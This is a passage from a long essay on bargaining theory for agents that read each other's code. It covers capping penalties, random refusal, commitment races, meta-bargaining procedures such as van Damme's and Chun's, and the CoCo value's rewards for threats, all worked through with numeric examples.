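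Armstrong's supporters replied, reasonably, that once the opponent has fixed its claim, a player's own penalty only reduces what both get, so each would like to lower its penalty towards zero. If both do so, they end up close to (11, 12). One supporter thought a zero penalty was best for agents that can reliably commit to ignoring blackmail and let others verify that commitment in their code. Even the reader who raised the pirate problem called penalties "training wheels" and expected them to shrink as agents got better at reading each other.

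The reply is weaker against threats, because when the penalty is zero, a player can threaten to adopt a harsher idea of fairness without losing anything. Armstrong accepted this but argued that every system has the same problem. Even if a random draw picks one player to dictate the outcome, each player can promise to be a kinder or crueller dictator depending on what the other promises.

A small positive penalty seems the sensible compromise. At k = 0.1, each player loses only 0.11 compared with Armstrong's outcome, and player 2 now has a definite reason not to skew its claim.

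### Refusing at random

Sometimes no intermediate deal is available. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can only accept or reject. If the second player rejects, both get nothing.

A responder who considers an even split of $10 fair could reject every offer below $5. The proposer then has no reason to offer less, but the responder gets nothing from anyone who honestly thinks $4 is fair. The responder does better by accepting low offers just rarely enough that the proposer earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. If the offer is x dollars, the proposer would keep 10 − x, so the responder should accept with a probability just below 5/(10 − x).

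An offer of $4 leaves $6 for the proposer. If the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the proposer averages just under $6 × 5/6 = $5, and the responder averages about $3.33. An offer of $1 leaves $9 for the proposer. The acceptance probability is then just below 5/9, which is still more than half, so the proposer again averages just under $9 × 5/9 = $5, and the responder averages about 56 cents.

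A comment on Yudkowsky's post contained an early version of this strategy. Player 1, who thinks (12, 12) is fair, accepts (11, 13) with probability 80% and otherwise defects throughout. Player 2 then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by agreeing to (12, 12), and player 1 averages 10.4. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between the two demands, which is the same weakness as in Armstrong's scheme. Lowering the probability slightly below 80% fixes it.

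If both players can randomise together, they do not have to settle for 10.4. They can play (12, 12) with probability 37.5%, (11, 13) with probability 50%, and no deal with probability 12.5%. The average is (11, 12), which is Armstrong's outcome again.

Random refusal caps only the proposer's average gain, so a greedy offer will often still be accepted in a single deal. The responder also needs to know how much the proposer would gain from each deal. This is easy in the ultimatum game, where the gains are amounts of money, but in general the responder may have to guess. If the proposer can make its gains look smaller than they are, the cap will be too high.

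### An incentive to agree, rather than to be fair

Yudkowsky claims that capping gives everyone an incentive to "obey the Galactic Schelling Point" and be fair. He argues that an agent does worse against a given opponent if it asks for more than the common idea of fairness would give it, and invites exploitation if it settles for less.

Both points are correct when everyone already agrees that (12, 12) is fair. But the cap player 2 faces depends on what player 1 thinks is fair. Suppose player 1 thinks (15, 9) is fair and applies a penalty of ½. If player 2 insists on (12, 12) with the same penalty, the two lists meet at a deal that would give it only 6, so it prefers to defect throughout and gets 8. Accepting (15, 9) would give it 9, so the cap gives player 2 an incentive to accept an unfair deal.

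Capping rewards players for agreeing with their opponents on a division rule. If everyone caps according to the Nash solution, nobody gains by demanding more than the Nash solution gives them. The same holds if everyone caps according to a rule that awards the whole gain to the player whose name comes first in the alphabet. Capping can therefore enforce a division rule, but the players must choose the rule some other way.

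For the same reason, capping doesn't remove the reward for preparation. In the earlier example, a device that could harm the other player raised its owner's share from five units to seven under an equal split of the gain. If the owner caps the other player's share according to this rule, the cap is now three, and the other player ends up with less than three if they ask for the original five.

Exploitable agents create another difficulty. In a reply to Armstrong, Yudkowsky imagined a population where most agents think N is fair, but a few will also accept a deal skewed against them. Say these few accept (11, 13). Under a zero penalty, player 2 should always claim 13, because it gets 13 from the exploitable agents and loses nothing against the rest. With a penalty of ½, claiming 13 gains one unit against an exploitable agent and loses one against a capping agent, so player 2 benefits on average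 only if more than half of the population is exploitable.

If all the agents yield to the temptation, they all do worse. Two agents who each claim 13 get (11, 11) with no penalty and (9, 9) with a penalty of ½, instead of the (12, 12) they could have had. Yudkowsky concluded that the penalty must be steep enough that the few exploitable agents don't tempt the others. This is the best argument against Armstrong's version. It also means that the right penalty depends on which other agents are around, and an agent may not know that.

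One reader asked whether agents should then adjust their idea of fairness to the population, but thought this would make them trivial to exploit. Another replied that it depends on the kind of adjustment. An agent might skew its claims against opponents who are vulnerable to this, but refuse to change its idea of fairness when the change would hurt it. Such an agent is hard to exploit, but it doesn't set a good example of fairness.

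Capping can also fail if the opponent has other options. Suppose a fair deal is 100 paperclips for $100, and the buyer values each paperclip at $1.50, for a gain of $50. A seller who disagrees with the buyer about fairness might offer 50 paperclips for $40, which limits the buyer's gain to $75 − $40 = $35. But if another shop makes the same offer, the buyer can get all 100 paperclips for $80 and gain $70, more than from the fair deal. Yudkowsky gives a similar example and concludes that the cap must apply to the opponent's final payoff after it has used all its opportunities.

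### The race to commit first

A cap deters an opponent that chooses its demand with the cap in mind, but not a program that is already irrevocably committed to a greedy demand. If such a program demands $6 out of $10, the other player can accept and get $4 for certain, or apply the cap and get $3.33 on average.

A player that applies the cap loses more when disagreement is more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose they get −100 each if they crash and 0 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If player 2 has committed to going straight, player 1 can hold it below 2 by swerving with probability 97%, which gives player 2 an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85. Player 1 then averages −3.97, whereas always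 swerving would have given it −1.

Committing early is therefore tempting if one expects the other side to give in. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when threats work and give in to threats that others are sure to carry out. In Chicken, the first such agent to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins. An agent counts as first if its opponent learns of its commitment before choosing its own, regardless of which agent committed earlier in clock time.

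If neither agent has learned of the other's commitment, the result may be disastrous. The post imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, and the other thinks the same about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war, even though reasonable economists might disagree about which solution is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gave a similar example in 2026 of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource.

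Capping makes such collisions much less destructive. If both sides claim 60%, each gets 40% with no penalty and 20% with a penalty of ½. Smaller overlaps cause smaller losses. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* works through a case in which each side claims 51% of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The destruction continues back and forth until each side has 47%. If each side claimed two-thirds under the same rule, nothing would be left.

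Whether capping also stops the race is less clear. It might, because a capping agent treats a commitment like any other demand. It accepts a demand for $6 with probability just under 5/6, however early or firmly the opponent committed to it. An opponent who foresees this does better by asking for $5.

But some opponents may not respond to anything, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Refusing such an opponent costs money and doesn't change its behaviour. In the discussion of the 2025 post, one reader answered that the refusal is meant to deter agents from becoming or creating rocks in the first place. If agents usually gave in to rocks, unfair bargainers would turn themselves into rocks and hide that they had done so on purpose.

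The post first suggests that agents might avoid the problem by making their own commitments before looking at each other's, but then identifies a possible flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy so that it gives in to rocks that became rocks before they could have known about the exception. This leaves the agent better off when it meets such rocks, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because nobody who knows about the exception can benefit from it. But if every agent reasons this way, committing in ignorance becomes a winning strategy, and the race may start again.

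A simpler reason for doubt is that a greedy agent can use a cap as easily as a fair one can. It decides that (15, 9) is fair before its opponent reads its code, then applies the usual penalty. If the opponent responds to incentives, it accepts 9. If the opponent has made the same decision with the roles reversed, they get no deal. Both kinds of agent rely on others to adjust to their caps. The fair agent's one real advantage is that many agents might independently arrive at an even split, while few would arrive at someone else's greedy demand. That helps in symmetric games, but much less in games where reasonable rules give different splits.

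### More than two players

With three or more players, one can collect what the others would have wasted. A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed that Alice and Bob, who disagree about fairness, should each receive what the other thinks they deserve, and that a third agent, Charlie, should get the rest. In the earlier example, Alice gets 11 out of 24, Bob gets 12, and Charlie gets 1. All three agents gain by joining this arrangement because each will sometimes be in Charlie's position.

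The scheme's weak point is bribery. If Bob can secretly agree with Charlie to share the leftovers, he has a reason to skew his claim and create more of them. The reader suggested giving everyone slightly less to offset the bribes, or including so many agents that bribery becomes impractical, but conceded that the idea fails for a deal that involves everyone, because nobody is left to take Charlie's role.

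Scott Garrabrant, with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, generalised Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players in *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017). Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, though it may be content to exploit others. As in the version described earlier, the players choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those in every fair set.

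This works only if at least one outcome belongs to all the sets. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such an outcome if three conditions hold. Each player must have an acceptable strategy whatever the others do, any mixture of two acceptable strategies must also be acceptable, and what a player finds acceptable must not change abruptly as the others change their behaviour.

One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore caps the other at 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome both accept is that each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 0.77, almost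 a quarter less than the 1 each would get from mutual cooperation. Most of this loss comes from the incompatible claims, since each would have got only 0.8 even without the penalty.

In another example, player 2 cooperates unconditionally and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. Player 1 objects only to outcomes in which player 2 gets more than player 1. Every outcome in which player 2 cooperates, from (1, 1) to (2, −1), is acceptable to both and Pareto-optimal. The procedure doesn't determine which of these they get. At (2, −1), player 2 gets less than the 0 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting.

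Another post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series discusses how a bystander can spoil the procedure. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third player who has no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Any change that helps the first two players then hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection. The first two players could therefore both end up defecting because of the bystander.

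The proposed repair is to settle the game in stages. Players whose payoffs and fair sets depend only on each other choose their strategies first, and the players who depend on them follow. The first two players can then cooperate whatever the bystander does. But a reader pointed out that the repair fails if the bystander must award a tiny bonus to one of the other two, because they then depend slightly on the bystander and mutual defection is possible again. This problem was acknowledged in reply to be unsolved. Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject, and referred an interested reader to Diffractor.

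### Where the fair outcome could come from

Yudkowsky hoped that learning how to implement a "magical" fair outcome might suggest what that outcome should be. Requiring the cap to be increasing doesn't narrow the choice, since any division rule can meet that requirement. One reader proposed maximising the product of the players' gains over the Nash equilibrium, and thought this was the only reasonable function that doesn't depend on the units of utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on them either, so independence from units isn't enough to single out the reader's rule.

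Another approach is to look for fairness in how agents learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starts with exact copies of one agent that play different roles in the same game. The agent's best policy is to maximise the sum of the payoffs in each role, weighted by its prior probability of finding itself in that role. These probabilities select a point on the Pareto frontier and so amount to a notion of fairness.

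This supplies a rule, but its result depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be each player. In the lopsided problem, an agent that considers both roles equally likely would choose (1, 1/2). If it thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of being player 2, it would choose (0, 1), leaving player 1 with nothing. Agents with different priors would disagree about fairness much as the agents in Yudkowsky's example do.

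The agenda also covers agents that are only similar to each other, with somewhat different priors and preferences. The author hopes to prove that such agents will play close to Pareto efficiency if they know how similar they are, and writes that it would be "fascinating" to recover something like Yudkowsky's proposal in this way. The agenda's one definite example is a game with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, so the agents have nothing to bargain over. They reach that outcome under certain assumptions about their possible payoffs.

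A later post on the same programme, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, describes a learning algorithm that arguably leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes in repeated games, though according to a comment on the post, "the jury is still very much out". Even if the algorithm works, agents that reliably reach the Pareto frontier can still disagree about which point on it to reach.

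## Letting the players bargain over the rule itself

Capping can enforce a division rule but can't select one, so perhaps the players should bargain over the rule too. Economists call this meta-bargaining. Each player names a division rule, and a fixed procedure turns the two rules into a deal. Naming a rule is then a move in a game, so we can ask which rule a self-interested player would name. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) with being the first to study players who bring different ideas of fairness to the same problem. Van Damme concluded that players should name the Nash solution.

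### Cutting the problem down

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes van Damme's procedure, which works as follows:

1. Apply each player's rule to the problem. Each player claims the payoff that its own rule gives it.
2. If both claims can be met at once, the players get what they claimed.
3. If not, remove every outcome that would give either player more than it claimed.
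4. Apply both rules to the outcomes that remain, and repeat.

The players have little reason to object to the third step, since it removes only outcomes that are better for them than what they asked for. But a rule may give a different result once those outcomes are removed.

In the lopsided problem from the first section, player 1 can get a payoff u₁ of at most 1, player 2 can get at most 1 − u₁/2, and both get zero without a deal. The Nash solution is (1, 1/2) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (2/3, 2/3). If each player names the rule that favours it, player 1 claims 1 and player 2 claims 2/3. Both claims can't be met, because player 2 can get only 1/2 when player 1 gets 1.

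The procedure therefore removes every outcome worth more than 2/3 to player 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and player 2's greatest possible gain has dropped from 1 to 2/3. The solution now satisfies u₂ = (2/3)u₁, so it moves to (6/7, 4/7). Player 2's claim falls to 4/7, which is still too much, so the procedure cuts again.

| Round | Nash solution | Player 1 claims | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Player 2 claims |
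|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1/2) | 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| 2 | (1, 1/2) | 1 | (6/7, 4/7) | 4/7 |
| 3 | (1, 1/2) | 1 | (14/15, 8/15) | 8/15 |
| 4 | (1, 1/2) | 1 | (30/31, 16/31) | 16/31 |

If player 2 claims c in one round, it claims 2c/(2c + 1) in the next. This is smaller than c whenever c is above 1/2, so the claim falls towards 1/2. After ten cuts, the claim is within 1/8000 of 1/2. The players end up at (1, 1/2), as if player 2 had named the Nash solution from the start.

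### Why player 1's claim stays put

The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of gains. If (1, 1/2) has the largest product among all the outcomes, it also has the largest product in any smaller set that contains it. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom from the first section. The cuts never remove (1, 1/2), because player 2 never claims less than 1/2.

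Nash's original argument for the solution relies on the same axiom. His other three axioms require the rule to pick a point on the Pareto frontier, treat the players alike when the problem is symmetric, and not depend on the units of utility. Kıbrıs gives a short proof that only the Nash solution satisfies all four, which is easy to follow on the lopsided problem. Doubling player 2's numbers and removing player 1's ceiling of 1 gives a frontier that runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0). This problem is symmetric, so the rule must choose (1, 1), which is (1, 1/2) in the old units. Restoring the ceiling removes only options the rule didn't choose, so by the fourth axiom the choice stays the same.

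Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the last step. Their replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that extra options not hurt a player if they leave the opponent's best possible payoff unchanged. A smaller problem shows the appeal. Its frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). The problem is symmetric, so both rules choose (2/3, 2/3). Adding the outcomes that turn it into the lopsided problem lets player 2 get at least as much as before, whatever player 1 gets, and leaves player 1's best possible payoff at 1. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 1/2), and player 2 loses a quarter of its payoff.

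It is hard to say which axiom is more reasonable, and there are positions in between. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's axiom and derives a class of rules with the Nash solution at one extreme. Van Damme also needed only a much weaker axiom than Nash's, called recursivity. Esteban and Sákovics explain in *Endogenous bargaining power* that recursivity concerns only the outcomes that the players' own demands have ruled out.

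But van Damme's procedure favours the Nash solution, because it only deletes outcomes and the Nash solution is the rule that deletions don't affect.

### What the theorem covers

According to a review of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme's theorem lets the players name only rules that satisfy Nash's first three axioms and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity requires that a player never end up worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

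Kıbrıs illustrates risk sensitivity with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If they don't agree, the candidate does not join and both get zero. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both set the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a payoff of √t, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to about 0.38. The Union gains under both rules, so both are admissible.

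The theorem says that the Nash solution is the only admissible rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both players name it, neither can gain by naming another admissible rule, whatever the problem. Each of the other rules fails this test in some problem. The lopsided problem is one where the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails:

| | Player 2 names Nash | Player 2 names Kalai-Smorodinsky |
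|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names Nash | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |
| Player 1 names Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/3, 1/2 | 2/3, 2/3 |

If both name the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, player 1 can move from 2/3 to 1 by naming the Nash solution instead. If both name the Nash solution, player 2 gets 1/2 whatever it does. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by naming the Nash solution here, so Kıbrıs's summary that both naming it is the unique equilibrium is a little too strong for a single problem. Player 2 has an incentive to name the Nash solution only when it considers problems that are lopsided the other way.

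So a player can safely name the Nash solution even when others name different admissible rules, because an opponent gains nothing by naming one that favours it more. This improves on capping, which protected whatever rule the other players believed in.

However, this protection covers only rules in the admissible set. Suppose player 2 names the alphabetical rule from earlier, and it gives player 2 the whole gain. Player 2 then claims 1. Player 1 names the Nash solution and also claims 1. No outcome gives either player more than 1, so there is nothing to cut, and the claims never change. The theorem avoids this deadlock by requiring symmetry, which excludes the alphabetical rule before play begins. But nobody can stop a player in a program game from submitting a program that names an asymmetric rule.

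*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes this restriction. Its game lets the players name any bargaining solution, works for any number of players, and still supports the Nash solution. The game's procedure differs from van Damme's, and the players would have to accept it first.

### When both players are modest

The bottom left cell of the table shows another weakness. If player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and player 2 names the Nash solution, player 1 claims 2/3 and player 2 claims 1/2. The claims are compatible, so the players get (2/3, 1/2). But they could have had (2/3, 2/3), which is better for player 2, or (1, 1/2), which is better for player 1.

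Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, pointed out that the procedure can miss the Pareto frontier and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions without this defect. Self-interested players would rarely have this problem, because player 1 loses by being modest. It matters more if programmers name the rule they sincerely think is fair, as some presumably would. LaVictoire's bargaining agents had a similar difficulty with generous players.

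### Another procedure, another winner

Chun modified van Damme's procedure, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reports that under this version a different solution, Kalai-Smorodinsky, is the only one that passes van Damme's test. Chun's procedure also misses the Pareto frontier, and the paper fixes this without changing which solution passes. An earlier paper by Naeve-Steinweg, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), modifies Chun's procedure so that the egalitarian solution passes instead. That solution gives both players equal gains in whatever units they use.

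In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), two players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if the game allows no revisions, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all of them.

A supporter of the Nash solution could reply that an unusual number of bargaining procedures lead to it. Haggling with alternating offers does, as described earlier. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) mentions an older scheme of mutual compromises, studied by Zeuthen and later Harsanyi, that also does. Nash proposed a game in which both players state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, the players get their disagreement payoffs with probability p and their demands otherwise. As p approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches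 the Nash solution.

This is some evidence that the Nash solution is a natural outcome of bargaining. The evidence is weaker because economists often start with a rule and look for a game that produces it, and they are good at finding one. Kıbrıs notes that Moulin did this for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in 1984, and that Miyagawa designed a class of such games in 2002. Miyagawa's games can produce any rule that maximises a score, provided the score rises with the players' payoffs and a mixture of two deals never scores lower than both of them. Both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions have this form.

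People seem to follow whichever rule the procedure favours. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2005) tested this with claims problems, in which several people claim a sum too small to pay them all. Suppose two creditors are owed 30 and 90, but only 60 is left. Equal awards give them 30 each, proportional division gives 15 and 45, and equal losses give 0 and 60. The experiment used three games, each with one of these rules as its only equilibrium outcome. In each game, the subjects easily converged to that rule.

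In a fourth game, any rule was an equilibrium as long as all the players chose it, and they overwhelmingly chose the proportional rule. So people can sometimes agree on a rule without a procedure that singles it out, at least when one rule is as familiar as proportional division. Programs written by strangers might manage the same in simple cases, but the fourth game rewarded players for matching, whereas in the lopsided problem each player wants the other to give way.

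No referee runs the procedure in a program game, so the programs must run it themselves, by reading each other's rules from the code and punishing an opponent that uses some other procedure. Player 2 can therefore influence which procedure is used. If both programs name the rule that their procedure favours, van Damme's procedure gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 1/2, while Chun's gives each player 2/3. The players have as much at stake in choosing a procedure as they had in choosing a rule, and their interests are just as opposed.

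### Negotiating inside a simulation

Unlike human negotiators, programs that read each other's code can hold their negotiation in a simulation and then act on the result. *To Boldly Code* tells a story about how this could work. It builds on the logical handshake, in which each program checks that the other will do its part of a plan and does its own part only if the check succeeds. Two FairBots do this when they prove that they will cooperate. The difficulty in the story is that the two programs have different criteria for which plan is fair.

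Alice and Bob each design a program, AliceBot and BobBot, for a game in which the two programs can't communicate. AliceBot simulates a negotiation between a copy of itself and a copy of BobBot in a different game where they can. AliceBot's copy states the conditions that the real AliceBot will check before carrying out a deal. BobBot's copy replies with three conditions of its own: that AliceBot has given it all the relevant information, that AliceBot will keep its side of the deal, and that the deal is fair by Bob's criterion.

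Bob's criterion slightly favours Bob, at least from AliceBot's point of view, because it is equivalent to offering Alice $48 out of $100. If BobBot had let Alice have $50, AliceBot would have let Bob have $50 as well. Instead, each side gets the equivalent of $47.98, the $48 offered to Alice minus a small penalty. The total is $95.96, about 96% of what the two could have achieved. The real programs then check that all the conditions hold and carry out the deal.

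The small losses are deliberate, because they give Alice and Bob a reason to bring their criteria closer together before they next write a program. But Bob has a much stronger incentive than Alice. Bob would have got $50 by adopting an even split, so the skewed criterion costs Bob $2.02. Alice would presumably have got $48 by accepting Bob's criterion, so resisting it costs Alice two cents. Armstrong's scheme, which has no penalty, would have given Alice $48 and Bob $50. This wastes about half as much but leaves Bob with no reason to change.

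This is a story with illustrative figures, but they show that a mild disagreement need not cost the players much. A larger one would cost more. If an offer of $30 were treated the same way, each side would get a little under $30, and together they would lose about 40% of the total.

The story also shows how the problem of choosing a procedure recurs. Bob built BobBot to look first at a different imaginary game. AliceBot's copy in that game recognises that the real AliceBot will ignore the result, so it stops with an error message. BobBot then falls back on analysing AliceBot's code, finds the game AliceBot is using, and negotiates there. The negotiation succeeds on Alice's terms because BobBot was flexible about the procedure and AliceBot was not. If neither had been flexible, they would have reached no deal. A self-interested programmer who expects flexible opponents would therefore rather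 write an inflexible bot like AliceBot. This recreates the commitment race, with programmers committing to procedures instead of demands.

### Does the regress shrink?

Bargaining over the procedure would itself need a procedure, and so on without end. This regress would be harmless if the players had less to disagree about at each level.

Some procedures do have this property. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) resolves a clash between two rules by improving the disagreement point in each round until it reaches the Pareto frontier. A simple way to improve it is to guarantee each player the smaller of the payoffs it would get under the two named rules. In the lopsided problem, this moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (2/3, 1/2), leaving only the segment of the frontier between (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 1/2) in dispute. This segment is a straight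 line, so with a suitable choice of units the remaining problem is symmetric. Both rules then choose the segment's midpoint, (5/6, 7/12), which settles the dispute in the second round.

The same should happen in many other problems. As the floor rises, the stretch of frontier above it gets shorter and, if the frontier is smooth, closer to a straight line. All rules that satisfy Nash's first three axioms agree on a straight line, so players with reasonable rules have less and less to disagree about.

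Guaranteeing the smaller payoff also rewards players for naming extreme rules. Player 2 gets 7/12 by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only 1/2 by agreeing to the Nash solution. It does even better by naming the alphabetical rule, because player 1's guarantee then stays at zero while player 2's rises from 1/2 to 3/4, then 7/8, and eventually to 1. Van Damme's procedure gives player 2 no such reward for naming an admissible rule, but it does this by selecting the Nash solution outright, and player 2 has no reason to agree to that in advance.

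Esteban and Sákovics avoid the problem of extreme rules by basing the guarantees on what would happen in a fight. Suppose two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, they would waste seven on lawyers, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. They can therefore agree at once to guarantee each other these amounts and argue only about the remaining seven. A fight over those seven would again give them two and one, which raises the guarantees to four and two. Repeating the argument leads to a full agreement, in which the sibling with the better lawyer gets 6⅔ euros and the other gets 3⅓.

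Here the regress does shrink to a single point. The result depends on who has the better lawyer, and neither sibling can change it by claiming to hold a different idea of fairness. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would split the seven euros equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5, so they also favour the sibling with the better lawyer, though by less.

None of these procedures takes into account how the disagreement point arose. In the earlier example where player 1 acquires a device that could harm player 2, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give (7, 3) instead of (5, 5). The players' claims therefore match in the first round whichever of the two solutions each player names, and player 1 gets two extra units without any dispute about fairness.

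## Rules that pay agents for the power to do harm

The harmful device benefits its owner by shifting the disagreement point, which we have so far taken as given. In most games, though, the disagreement point depends on what the players do if talks fail, and they can plan those actions to influence the bargain.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to this situation. Each player first commits to a threat, the strategy it will play if there is no deal. The two threats played against each other set the disagreement point, and the players then apply the Nash solution. A player therefore chooses its threat to get a better deal, and may not want to carry it out.

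Side payments make the effect easy to calculate. Let T be the highest total the players can reach, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. Money moves between the players at one to one, so the Nash solution splits the gain equally, and player 1 gets

d₁ + ½(T − d₁ − d₂) = ½T + ½(d₁ − d₂).

The threats don't affect T, so player 1 wants the difference d₁ − d₂ as large as possible and player 2 wants it as small as possible. A threat that would reduce player 1's payoff by ten units and player 2's by thirty raises player 1's share by ten. So choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and by von Neumann's theorem such a game has a single value.

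All this requires binding threats, a strong assumption about people but a natural one about programs, since a submitted program does whatever its text specifies. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* gave Nash's solution a firmer foundation and applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where threats are easier to enforce.

John Harsanyi reached the same two-player solution by another route in 1963 and extended it to any number of players. Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed solutions of their own. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that all of these coincide in two-player games with side payments. The common answer is the CoCo value mentioned earlier, and they give a direct formula for it:

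player 1 gets ½ max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ val(U₁ − U₂),

player 2 gets ½ max(U₁ + U₂) − ½ val(U₁ − U₂).

Here U₁ and U₂ are the players' payoffs, and val(U₁ − U₂) is the value of the zero-sum game in which player 1 maximises U₁ − U₂ and player 2 minimises it. The formula works because each player's payoff equals the average of the two payoffs plus half of U₁ − U₂ for player 1, or minus half of it for player 2. Both players want the average to be higher, but their interests in the difference are opposed.

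In many games the result seems reasonable. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The highest total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. In the zero-sum game both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100, a difference of $200. CoCo therefore gives vendor 1 $340 + $100 = $440 and vendor 2 $340 − $100 = $240, so vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay away. Neither vendor has made a nasty threat, because both would have gone to the beach anyway.

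### A button that Bob never presses

In another game, this time with side payments, only Bob acts. He can be Selfish, which gives Alice 10 and himself 40, or Helpful, which gives Alice 50 and himself 30. Helpful gives the highest total, 80. Bob's best threat is Selfish, which puts him 30 ahead of Alice. CoCo splits the 80 equally and then moves half of that 30 from Alice to Bob, giving Alice 40 − 15 = 25 and Bob 40 + 15 = 55. So Bob is Helpful and Alice pays him 25.

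Suppose Bob acquires a third action, Burn, which gives Alice −60 and Bob 40. Bob gets the same payoff from Burn as from Selfish, but Burn puts him 100 ahead of Alice. CoCo now gives Alice 40 − 50 = −10 and Bob 40 + 50 = 90. Bob still plays Helpful, but Alice pays him 60 instead of 25, which leaves her worse off than if he had played Selfish.

Burn would do Alice 70 units more harm than Selfish would, and having that option raises Bob's payoff by 35, half of the extra harm. In Diffractor's version, an action is worth $500 in the negotiation if its owner doesn't care about it and the other player would pay $1000 to avoid it.

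CoCo does take account of how much carrying out a threat would hurt the player who makes it. The table below shows what happens if burning gives Bob a lower payoff than Selfish. It also covers a popular alternative that Kalai and Kalai discuss, which equally splits what the players gain over their maximin payoffs.

| Cost of burning to Bob | CoCo (Alice, Bob) | Equal split over maximin payoffs |
|---|---|---|
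| 0 | −10, 90 | −10, 90 |
| 30 | 5, 75 | −10, 90 |
| 70 | 25, 55 | −10, 90 |
| 200 | 25, 55 | −10, 90 |

Under CoCo, Bob gains nothing from being able to burn if burning would hurt him at least as much as it would hurt Alice. The alternative rewards him even for a threat that would ruin him, because Alice's maximin payoff depends only on what he could do to her. CoCo therefore rewards fewer threats, but it still rewards those that would hurt Bob less than Alice.

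### Stable when shared, and still an arms race

CoCo is stable when shared. Suppose each player submits a program that carries out the CoCo deal if the other program matches, and otherwise plays its best strategy in the zero-sum game. A player who switches to another program gets half the players' total payoff plus half the difference between its payoff and the opponent's. The total can't exceed the maximum, and the opponent's strategy keeps the difference from exceeding the value of the zero-sum game, so the player can't get more than its CoCo payoff. The same argument applies if the player switches to a program that plays its maximin strategy, so CoCo is also worth joining.

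In the game with Burn, Alice could submit a program that refuses to pay, but Bob's program would then burn, leaving her with −60 instead of −10. She is therefore right to pay, given the game she is in. But before the game began, Bob had good reason to spend up to 35 on acquiring Burn, and the stability test doesn't cover that incentive.

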